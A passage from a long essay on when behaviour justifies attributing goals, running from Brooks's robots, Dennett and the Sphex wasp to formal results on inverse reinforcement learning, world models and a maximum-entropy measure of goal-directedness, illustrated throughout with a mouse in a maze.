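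People at Brooks's talks often challenged him in this way, betting that some change to a robot's surroundings would make it do the wrong thing. He thought that tests should come from situations that arise naturally, because a robot built to solve obscure puzzles becomes more complicated and less robust. This is sensible engineering, but we need unusual situations to tell whether the goal adds anything to a list of modules, because the two often predict the same behaviour in ordinary ones.

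Most of Herbert's behaviours were stages in one routine, so a failure at any stage could leave the can on the desk. Under Bennett's unity condition, different routes to the same outcome count for more. Brooks gives a small example, a program that followed moving objects with two unreliable vision routines. One tracked a blob in the image and often lost it. The other detected motion but produced many false signals, especially while the robot itself was moving. The robot switched routines whenever one failed, and so reliably followed a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug. Nothing in the program stood for an object, but "it follows whatever is moving" describes what the two routines achieved together better than a description of either one does.

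Another of the robots, Toto, shows that a system can represent a goal without a central controller. Toto built a map out of active units, one for each landmark, with links between neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from that destination's unit through the links and guided the robot there. No unit contained the whole route or directed the others. A representational realist could still say that the destination's activated unit represented Toto's goal, at least until the robot arrived.

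### Order without a controller

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) to answer the objection that behaviour can't be organised around a goal unless something in the system does the organising. Anscombe discussed Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which a person starts with something they want and a fact about how to get it, and reasons to an action. For example, Nora wants tea, and tea needs boiling water, so she fills the kettle. Anscombe valued the syllogism because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", though she thought it would usually be absurd as a description of what goes through somebody's mind.

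Dennett adds that such an order could be the combined effect of "very many concrete minutiae", with no orderly process behind it. This would be an odd coincidence if nothing had shaped the details. He therefore points to regularities that persist because selection favours good design. They differ from a planet's orbit, which simply follows from the laws of physics, and from the work of a clerk who consults a rule book. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although the bird doesn't represent them. Similarly, a system that designs itself, through evolution or learning, may settle into a rule that a good designer would have chosen, without representing the rule anywhere.

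This is a good answer to the objection. Selection can weed out combinations of policies that work badly together, so the remaining policies may serve a single outcome even though none of them takes account of the others. But it doesn't follow that every orderly system has goals. A wing, for example, is well ordered but has no goals. Anscombe says that intentional actions have a certain order, but she doesn't say that everything with this order has intentions.

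Selection also tests policies only in the circumstances that arise. If selection alone has coordinated a patchwork's policies, we should expect them to work together in familiar circumstances and perhaps to fail in unfamiliar ones. An animal that can work out how to get what it wants should cope better with unfamiliar circumstances.

### The wasp that checks her burrow

Many philosophers have thought that the digger wasp Sphex fails this kind of test. She paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the famous story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance but goes in to check again, and she repeats this forty times if the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

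If the wasp wanted the cricket in the burrow, we would expect her to pull it straight in after the first few checks. Her behaviour looks more like a chain of context-bound policies, in which finding a cricket at the entrance triggers an inspection, even if she has just done one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded in 2004 that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence. Dennett retold or mentioned the story over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

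Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its sources and found that they don't support it in this form. Philosophers took it from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The book's references include a popular work on biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which contains the same story. But Wooldridge left out the next sentences in that work, which report that George and Elizabeth Peckham had repeated the experiment with an American Sphex that eventually dragged her prey straight in.

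The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first reported the forty repetitions in 1879, had mixed results. Wasps in one colony kept checking as long as he kept moving the cricket. Wasps in another colony of the same species began to pull the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials. The Peckhams' wasp pulled the cricket straight in after four moves on each of two days and after seven on another. Keijzer also describes later studies of related wasps, in which some repeated the check three or four times and others up to twenty times before they stopped.

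The most systematic test he found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen different places. Of 31 wasps, twelve repeated the check all fifteen times and ten broke out of the loop. Five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So a substantial minority did what the story describes, at least up to fifteen times, but the story isn't true of digger wasps in general.

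Repeating the check isn't good evidence against a goal. Walter Teschner, who studied digger wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them have to enter the burrow to turn round, because they come out head first to grab the prey. Brockmann thought the repetition helped wasps deal with prey that could get stuck in the entrance. Even a householder, who certainly has goals, can be made to open the door repeatedly by a child who keeps ringing the bell and running away.

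Breaking out of the loop isn't strong evidence for a goal either, since the urge to check might wear off. Teschner saw stronger evidence, though only once and in one wasp, on a steep slope where the wasp failed six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt, the wasp seized it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. We would expect her to try something different after repeated failures if she wanted the caterpillar in the burrow, but not if she were following a fixed chain of triggers.

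Keijzer suggests that people like the Sphex story partly because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely. In an experiment he cites, moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. If he is right, the story may persuade us that the wasp has no goals by making her look controlled, whether or not her repeated behavior is good evidence for that conclusion.

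### Four verdicts on the mouse

We can apply this kind of test to the mouse. It may have one goal, cheese, and fail to reach it in the dark through ignorance or error. It may instead have two goals (cheese in the light and the left side in the dark), a single context-indexed goal that covers both, or only two habits.

All four verdicts fit the trials we have seen, so we need situations the mouse hasn't met. We could block the usual way into the left arm but leave a way round. If the mouse has learned elsewhere that pressing a pedal turns on a light, we could put the pedal at the fork. We could also run the maze at dusk, with the cheese on the right.

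| Verdict | Dark, left arm blocked | Dark, with a light pedal | Dusk, cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal plus error | Goes right | Presses it | Goes right if it can see the cheese |
| Several goals, one per context | Looks for another way left | Has no reason to press it | Pursues the cheese or the left side |
| One context-indexed goal | Looks for another way left | Has no reason to press it | No prediction until we add an entry for dusk |
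| No goal | Keeps trying to turn left, or does something unrelated | Presses it only if that is also a habit | Makes whichever turn the dim light triggers |

If the mouse only wants cheese and doesn't know where it is, it should press the pedal and look. It should also go right as soon as it finds the left arm blocked, because the cheese is just as likely to be in the right arm. But if we explain its failures as bad reasoning, we have to say in advance which mistakes it will make.

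A mouse with several goals and a mouse with one context-indexed goal behave the same way in the dark unless they can look ahead. Suppose a mouse with several goals can foresee that it will go after the cheese once the light is on. In the dark, it wants only to end up on the left, so it has a reason to avoid the pedal. In the light, it wants cheese, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning the light off. A mouse with one context-indexed goal has neither reason, because it achieves that goal by reaching the cheese in the light or the left side in the dark.

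A mouse made only of context-bound policies wouldn't look ahead in this way, so we would predict the same behavior whether we counted one goal or two.

### A goal that fits anything

A more serious problem with the context-indexed goal is that some goal of this kind fits any behaviour. For any policy π, we can say that the system's goal in each context *c* is to do π(*c*), and the system then achieves its goal in every context. This gives a goal to the lectern, and to the mouse that walks in circles when the floor is damp. If a mouse turns left or right in each of ten contexts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies and one goal of this kind for each, so saying that the mouse has one of these goals rules out none of the policies.

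Dennett also points out that "Alf is tall and Bill is tall", and so on for everybody in the room, is a very inefficient way to state a generalisation. A goal with a separate entry for each situation is inefficient in the same way.

We shouldn't conclude that goals can't depend on context. One pattern Dennett describes in Ella's behaviour is that she wants to talk about football on Mondays. This single description covers every Monday, and we can test it next week. It also lets us predict that she will find someone else to talk to if her husband is out.

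We can restrict context-indexed goals by holding the mouse to the same requirements. We must fix the contexts before the test, and there must be far fewer entries than situations. Each entry should also name an outcome the system can reach in more than one way, not a movement. "Cheese in the light, the left side in the dark" is short enough, with only two entries. But the left side counts as an outcome only if the mouse passes the test with the blocked arm. And for the attribution to cover dusk, we must say beforehand which entry applies.

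### Fragmented minds

Some philosophers think that people's minds are divided by context too. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations, but none contained all three beliefs. When he noticed the contradiction, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

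Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He said that a person can be in two belief states at once, each of which shows itself in different kinds of situation. Because both states are stable, the person isn't changing their mind when the situation changes.

In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's mind with a table that lists which information is available for which purpose. For example, someone may read the word "dreamt" without difficulty but be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt". The information is available to them for reading but not for searching for a word.

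If each fragment can have its own coherent attitudes, we could say that the mouse has one fragment that wants cheese and another that wants the left side. This would support attributing several goals to it. But Lewis's example and the example about "dreamt" divide up a person's information, not their desires. We could equally say that the mouse always wants cheese and has some information that it can use only in the light.

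This makes the test with the bell that rings from the cheese's arm less decisive. If the mouse learned about the bell in the light and ignored it in the dark, it might still want cheese in the dark but be unable to use what it knew, like the person who can't think of "dreamt". It would be better to teach the mouse about the bell in the dark.

If we can add fragments freely, we can explain anything, because any action looks rational once we invent a fragment for it. Lewis's fragments could each explain more than one action. His belief about Nassau Street, for example, could have guided his walks, his sketch maps and the directions he gave to visitors. So far, we have seen only one response from the mouse's dark mechanism, a left turn, and we can predict that without attributing a coherent set of attitudes.

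Lewis could also bring his fragments together and repair the contradiction. The mouse can't do this if its mechanisms are separate, so learning about the shocks in the light wouldn't help it in the dark.

### When no fact decides

Dennett argues in *True Believers* that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, the intentional stance doesn't yield a clear and stable interpretation of what they believe or want. He thinks no fact settles exactly which beliefs and desires a person has in these "degenerate cases", whereas a strong realist would say that the person has definite beliefs we have failed to discover. Dennett compares these cases to a partly melted audio amplifier, which we can no longer describe with an ordinary wiring diagram.

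He denies that this makes belief subjective. In his view, it is an objective fact, with an objective explanation, that nothing settles the matter in a given case. The amplifier's wiring is likewise an objective matter, since anyone who examines the melted part can see why no normal diagram would describe it.

Contradiction alone doesn't show that there is no fact about what someone believes. Lewis's old beliefs about Princeton look like one of Dennett's degenerate cases because they contradicted one another, but Lewis still described them quite definitely by saying which beliefs belonged together. Dennett holds that a person's beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation, so he has good reason to accept Lewis's description if it would have predicted what Lewis did in each kind of situation better than any other.

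Unlike the melted amplifier, the mouse behaves consistently in each kind of lighting, and both of its mechanisms may be working perfectly. We don't yet know which verdict is right, but the blocked-arm and pedal tests could rule some out. Dennett's claim would apply if no such test could distinguish between two of the verdicts, or if the mouse behaved so erratically at dusk that no set of wants and beliefs predicted what it did. Even then, we might have missed a better interpretation.

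### Whose goal is it?

Even if a patchwork's behaviour fits a goal, the goal might belong to one of its parts, to the whole, or to whoever or whatever selected the parts. We can usually rule out a part that does only one thing. Herbert's hand closes when something breaks the beam, and we predict nothing more by supposing that the hand wants a can.

A system can do something that none of its parts does. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each controlled by a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One behaviour drove a car towards moving objects, and another stopped it when something was too close in front. Together they made the car follow things without running into them. If anything had the goal of staying close without touching, it was the car, because neither behaviour would have produced that result alone. But the two rules are so simple that we may not need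 to attribute a goal to the car to predict what it does.

The goal may also belong to a designer rather than to the robot. Brooks's group wanted a robot that collected cans, and they chose Herbert's behaviours accordingly. We could separate their goal from Herbert's by changing the circumstances so that the two differ. If everybody in the office switched to glass bottles, the engineers could adapt the laser system to find bottles, but unless they did, Herbert would presumably keep looking for things shaped like cans.

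Evolution makes the question harder, because it has no plans of its own. Dennett says that the intentional stance works on people because evolution has designed us to want what we ought to want. But the reason evolution favoured a behaviour needn't be the animal's reason for doing it. If Brockmann is right, digger wasps return to their burrows partly because prey can get stuck in the entrance, and a wasp can benefit from returning without representing that problem. On theories such as Millikan's, which derive an inner state's meaning from its history, this fact would help determine what the state is for, but it wouldn't make the goal evolution's instead of the wasp's.

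We learn more about the wasp's own goals from what she does when her usual method fails, as on the steep slope. The same is true of the mouse. Its trainer may have wanted an animal that finds cheese, or just to study left turns, but either way we would have to put the pedal in the maze to find out whether the mouse uses it.

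## Mathematical results on what behaviour leaves open

Suppose we had tested the mouse in every possible situation, including those with the pedal, the bell and the blocked arm, and knew exactly what it would do in each. Researchers have proved several theorems about whether we would then know what it wants. Most of them imply that we would not, unless we also assumed something about what the mouse believes or how well it reasons.

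### A reward that fits every policy

In many of these theorems, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world, or to every action in every state. An agent pursues the goal by trying to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They found that even if we know how the environment works and that the agent's policy is optimal, a large set of reward functions would make that policy optimal.

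One solution is a constant reward. If every place in the maze is worth the same to the mouse, no turn is better than any other, so whatever the mouse does is optimal. In a university lecture, Martin calls this a degenerate solution because it explains any policy.

To state the condition formally, let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and let P_a contain the probabilities when it takes some other action *a*. The policy is optimal for the rewards R if, in every state and for every *a*,

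(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number below 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent expects from each state onwards, so the condition means that the agent never gains by doing something else for one step. If R is a constant *c*, every state is worth *c*/(1 − γ), and the left-hand side is zero for every policy.

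Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a constant reward function. But if rewards can range from −1 to 1 and depend on every detail of the trial, it gives the mouse the empty goal of doing whatever the mouse does. We get the widest margin by giving 1 to the arm the mouse enters and −1 to the other arm in each of the four kinds of trial.

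### A world in which only this behaviour succeeds

Ng and Russell's observer knows the environment and has to infer only the rewards, whereas Dennett's also attributes beliefs, which may be false. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, allow for this by combining the attributed goal and beliefs in one imaginary environment. This environment responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system may not be able to detect. The system's goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. We may attribute the environment to the system if no other policy would do better in it than the system's own.

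We can attribute at least one such environment to every system, because in a world where success never happens, all policies do equally well. This is the constant reward again. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour in some environment. If S(π, ε) is the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in environment ε, their theorem is:

π is deterministic if and only if there is some ε such that S(π, ε) > S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

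A deterministic policy never leaves anything to chance. The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs the environment directly from the policy. Suppose the mouse believes that it has a three-in-four chance of success at every step as long as it has always turned as its policy prescribes, and that a single wrong turn ends all hope of success. If it keeps to its policy for ever, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it makes a wrong turn at the third step, it has had only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. That small risk is enough to make the actual policy better than any other.

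The theorem excludes random policies because a random policy is a mixture of others. Suppose a mouse in the dark tosses a coin once to decide which way it will always turn. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for always turning left and always turning right. At least one of those two policies must do at least as well as the average, so tossing the coin can't be the only best policy.

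The mouse that fears a fatal wrong turn can still revise its beliefs consistently as it learns, so requiring it to do so doesn't exclude the strange environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, the rest of the policy remains optimal after we update the environment by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The update must also assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet. This is reasonable because a system that needs only one success can ignore the possibility that it has already had it.

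McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it rules out identifying agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. Every deterministic system passes that test, including the lectern. They also note that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. They suspect that it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain what a real agent does by saying it believes that doing anything else would be fatal.

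Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs would exclude the belief that one wrong turn is fatal, because the mouse has had no experience that would teach it this. But the rule relies on what we know about the mouse's life, which isn't part of its policy.

### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

So far we have assumed that the system chooses well, given its goal and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits the agent if *p*(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment completely.

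For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them fit. The proof takes one line, since we can choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three pairs that fit any policy whatever. For the mouse, they are:

| Reading | Rewards | How the mouse chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for the turn it makes, 0 for the other | Takes the turn with the higher reward |
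| Anti-rational | −1 for the turn it makes, 0 for the other | Takes the turn with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for both turns | Follows π, whatever the rewards are |

We can reverse any other reading in the same way. Let −*p* be the planner that does with R what *p* would do with −R. Then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π. If we can describe a mouse as wanting cheese and finding the best route to it, we can also describe it as hating cheese and always choosing the worst way to avoid it. Making the cheese unpleasant wouldn't help us choose between these descriptions. If the mouse then ran less, we could say that it wanted the cheese less, or that it hated the cheese less and was not as bad at avoiding it.

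Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and rewards doesn't select the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the rewards, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing two signs adds very little length, so R and −R are always about equally simple.

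The length of a program depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the pair we would accept for a human being is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what is rational, so the pair would contain choices that we can't derive from the policy.

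The result is less damaging for a simple goal-seeker than it first appears. To reward an animal for "whatever it does", a program must first work out what it does. If the animal finds cheese in thousands of different mazes, the shortest way to work this out may be to calculate the route to the cheese. The description meant to replace the goal would then contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann could rightly reply that it would also contain the calculation with the signs reversed. We exclude the cheese-hating mouse because by "goal" we mean an outcome that a system acts to bring about.

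That definition helps less with Smith, who eats chocolate although he knows it will give him hives. He may want the chocolate more than he minds the hives, or he may mind the hives more and be weak-willed. Both readings are ordinary, and both may fit everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about such cases must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and think nobody could learn them from observation alone. Dennett's instruction to attribute the desires a creature *ought* to have is one such assumption.

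### Reading beliefs from inner states

The theorems about policies say nothing about what is inside a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine whose inner workings we know completely. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must collect rewards without being able to see the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo ask whether we can interpret each inner state *m* as a set of probabilities ψ(*m*) about the hidden part of the world. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

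- When an input moves the machine from one inner state to another, the attributed probabilities must change as Bayes' rule requires.
- In every inner state, the machine must do what would be best given those probabilities and the attributed rewards. Formally, its output ω(*m*) must equal π\*(ψ(*m*)), where π\* is the optimal policy for the problem.

In Biehl and Virgo's worked example, the machine's inner state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. Biehl and Virgo interpret the number as the probability that the world is in a particular one of two hidden states, and show that it changes exactly as that probability should.

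A mouse could meet the conditions with three inner states. It enters state A and turns left when it sees cheese on the left, enters state B and turns right when it sees cheese on the right, and enters state C and turns left in the dark. We can interpret A as certainty that the cheese is on the left, B as certainty that it is on the right, and C as having no idea which side it is on. Given these beliefs and a desire for cheese, each turn is at least as good as any other the mouse could make.

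But we could also interpret A as certainty that a cat is on the right, B as certainty that a cat is on the left, and C as having no idea where the cat is. If the mouse wants to avoid cats, the same turns are optimal and the beliefs change just as consistently. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so this interpretation is allowed even though the maze has never contained a cat.

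Every deterministic machine meets their conditions for some problem. We can say that the machine believes the world contains an exact copy of its own inner workings, and that it gets a reward for doing whatever the copy would do. Its inner state then always matches the state it attributes to the copy. So the test can show that a machine's inner states don't fit a particular set of beliefs and rewards, but it can't show that the machine has no beliefs or goals at all.

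Dretske, Millikan and Shea would say that the test omits what gives an inner state its meaning. State A came to turn the mouse left because of cheese, and no cat was involved. A representational realist can therefore reject the interpretation involving a cat, but only by appealing to the mouse's history or surroundings as well as its inner states.

### Competent agents need a model of the world

Some theorems support the view that capable agents must have some internal structure. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. A causal model describes what would happen if somebody intervened. For example, if a bell usually rings from the arm of a maze that has the cheese, a causal model distinguishes between moving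 the cheese and moving the bell. The result holds regardless of how the agent learned or how it works internally.

Richens and colleagues go further in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, such as bringing the environment into a certain state, and does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals that take several steps. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can use it to calculate the probabilities that govern the environment. By "world model" they mean these probabilities, though the term has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

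A simple case shows why such a calculation is possible. Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. We offer the agent two ways to achieve its goal. It can pull the left lever and then get the door to open more than 50 times in 100 pushes, or it can pull the right lever and get it to open 50 times or fewer. A competent agent pulls the lever with the better chance, so we learn from its choice whether the door opens more than half the time. We then vary the threshold of 50 until the agent switches levers, which gives us an estimate of the probability that the door opens. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the original theorem guarantees that the error in such estimates is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how many steps the goals require. Making the goals four times as long therefore halves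 the limit on the error. The 2026 paper extends the result to less capable agents, to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

However, an agent's world model doesn't determine its goal. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any objective, so a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it could have identical models of the maze. Richens and colleagues also assume that we know the agent's goals because we gave them to it. They contrast this with the problem that Ng and Russell studied, in which we know the policy and the environment model and look for the goal. We can't do either calculation with the policy alone.

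The theorem proves that we can recover a model from the agent's policy, not that the agent contains a representation in Fodor's or Shea's sense. If a machine like Block's looked up the right action for every goal and situation in an enormous list, we could recover the same probabilities from the list, although no part of the machine would stand for them or use them to decide anything.

The world-model theorems may not apply to patchwork systems. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that consider only the next step needn't have learned a world model. A context-bound policy such as "turn left in the dark" doesn't have to plan ahead or cope with changes, so a system made of such policies could do well in its usual surroundings without a world model. If the system also did well on many unfamiliar tasks that take several steps, their theorem would apply to it, however separate its parts were.

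### Which kind of objectivity is at risk

The theorems about policies cast doubt on the claim that only one attribution fits a system's behaviour. They don't make predictive success any less objective, because they assume that we can already predict everything the system does, and every attribution they allow gives exactly the same predictions.

Dennett's view that such ties are practically negligible for humans can be true only of the interpretations left after we exclude the strange ones, and we need reasons other than fit to exclude them. A cheese-lover who chooses well and a cheese-hater who chooses badly always do the same thing, so Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius works here, although it failed for Ella. It doesn't work for every pair of rival interpretations. In the classical theorems of decision theory, the numbers that represent a person's preferences are unique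 except for fairly simple changes such as the choice of scale, but McGregor and colleagues note that the environments we can attribute to one policy may have very little in common.

No theorem about policies can show whether anything inside the system corresponds to the goal. Biehl and Virgo's work does show that inspecting the inside has limits, since we couldn't tell from a complete diagram of the mouse's three states whether they concern cheese or cats.

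### Ways to narrow the candidates

One reply is to allow only certain goals. Ng and Russell consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features. For the mouse, we could give reaching the cheese a weight of *c* and being on the left a weight of *l*. In the light, the mouse turns right when the cheese is there, so *c* must be greater than *l*. In the dark, it turns left even when the cheese is on the right. If it knew where the cheese was, *l* would have to be greater than *c*, which contradicts its behaviour in the light. But if it thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the expected reward is *c*/2 + *l* for turning left and *c*/2 for turning right, so it will turn left as long as *l* is greater than zero.

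If we allow only these two features, we must conclude that the mouse wants cheese, doesn't know where the cheese is in the dark, and has a weaker preference for the left that settles ties. This is far more definite than anything we could conclude when we allowed every goal, and it predicts that the mouse will go right in the dark if a bell it has learned to trust rings from there. But the conclusion depends on which features we chose. If we had also allowed "being on the left in the dark", we could have explained the same turns without assuming that the mouse was ignorant of anything. We can justify leaving that feature out by what we know about mice's needs, but not by the four kinds of trial.

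Another reply is to assume that agents reason imperfectly in a specific way, such as choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a mouse then goes to the cheese nine times out of ten and to the empty arm otherwise, the cheese must be worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more to it than the empty arm. We could not calculate this difference if the mouse never made mistakes. When actions have later consequences, we can infer from the frequencies only the combined value of the immediate reward and everything that follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can recover the immediate rewards, up to an added constant, if we observe the same agent in sufficiently different environments or when it discounts later rewards at two different rates.

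This works only if the agent makes mistakes in the assumed way. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's mistakes are systematic, and that someone who treats a repeated mistake as noise will infer the wrong goal. For example, if the mouse turns left in every dark trial because of a bias, we will conclude that it strongly prefers the left.

Limits on memory can also change which behaviour we count as rational. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed one. He leaves too early if he always turns off, and misses his exit if he never does. If he turns off with probability *q* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver with no memory. Without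 that limit, no random policy could be uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this may help to rank attributions. To use such limits fairly, we would have to measure them separately, for instance by testing the driver's memory or the mouse's eyesight.

A third reply, based on McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, is that rival interpretations should disappear as we observe more complex behaviour. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5 bits of information, compared with 4.7 for a letter chosen at random. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, helps rule out wrong keys. After about 28 letters, we should expect only one key to give sensible English. After 40, the chance that any wrong key also does so is about one in a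 trillion.

The calculation works because the number of keys stays the same as the message gets longer. If the key is as long as the message, with a separate shift for each letter, any six-letter code can be decoded as CHEESE or SHOCKS, and a longer message doesn't help. McGregor and colleagues' imaginary environment is a key of this kind, because it contains a complete copy of the behaviour it explains. McCarthy's point is therefore a good answer to the theorems only if we first limit the beliefs, goals and kinds of planner we will attribute. Even then, we must exclude anti-rational planners separately, because the reversed reading fits messages of any length.

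The mouse's four kinds of trial, with two possible turns in each, allow only 2⁴ = 16 different policies, so if we consider more than sixteen combinations of goals and beliefs that each predict a definite turn in every trial, at least two must predict the same turns. Adding ten more situations with two possible responses each would allow 16,384 policies. The extra observations help if one set of goals and beliefs produces the mouse's behaviour in all the situations. If the mouse is a patchwork, each of its mechanisms may need its own interpretation, in which case observing one mechanism would not help us interpret the others.

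## Measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett left open how reliably the intentional stance must predict a system's behaviour. The theorems about policies don't answer this, because they allow only attributions that fit the behaviour perfectly, and most attributions we make sometimes predict wrongly. For example, "It wants cheese" correctly predicts the light-and-dark mouse's turn on 75 per cent of trials, and it isn't obvious whether that is a good score.

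### Why accuracy alone misleads

An accuracy figure means little unless we also know how well we could predict without the theory, and how well anybody could predict from the same information. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that 55 per cent accuracy is very good for predicting from past prices whether a share will rise or fall, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movement.

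The mouse can turn only left or right, so a coin toss would predict its turn correctly half the time. Predicting that it will go for the cheese is right 75 per cent of the time, but so is always predicting left, because the mouse turns left in three of the four kinds of trial. An accuracy of 75 per cent therefore can't establish that the mouse wants cheese unless it also establishes that the mouse has a habit of turning left.

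Predictive gain shows more than accuracy does. If a description is right with frequency *p*, and we know this but can't tell which predictions will fail, it gains 1 − H(*p*) bits per two-way choice, where H is the same function that gave the cost of correcting noisy dots. The gain is 0 bits at 50 per cent, 0.19 at 75 per cent, 0.71 at 95 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. We can score several descriptions of the mouse in this way:

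| Description | Right in the light | Right in the dark | Gain in bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants cheese, but sometimes slips | 100% | 50% | 0.19 |
| It usually turns left | 50% | 100% | 0.19 |
| It wants cheese, but can't tell where it is in the dark | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| It wants cheese, can't tell where it is in the dark, and slightly prefers the left | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| It wants cheese in the light and the left side in the dark | 100% | 100% | 1 |
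| It has one habit for the light and another for the dark | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The first and third descriptions attribute the same goal and are right equally often, but the third gains more than twice as much because we can use it to judge when to be confident. In the light we can bet everything on the cheese, and in the dark we shouldn't bet at all. A goal's score therefore depends on the beliefs we attribute along with it.

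No description could predict the mouse's behaviour in these four kinds of trial better than the last three do. One of them attributes a single fixed goal to the mouse, another a goal that varies with context, and the last no goal at all, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the mouse wants anything.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best.

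In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

The goal doesn't tell us how often the mouse will succeed, since a cheese-seeker may be skilful or clumsy. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the "maximum entropy" policy, and it avoids building in assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single choice it has the form

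π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[U | *d*′, *s*])

Here *s* is what the mouse observes, *d* is an action, E[U | *d*, *s*] is the utility we expect from that action, and the sum runs over all the actions *d*′ the mouse could take. β measures the mouse's competence. When β is zero the mouse chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

The score of a policy π is then

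MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*))]

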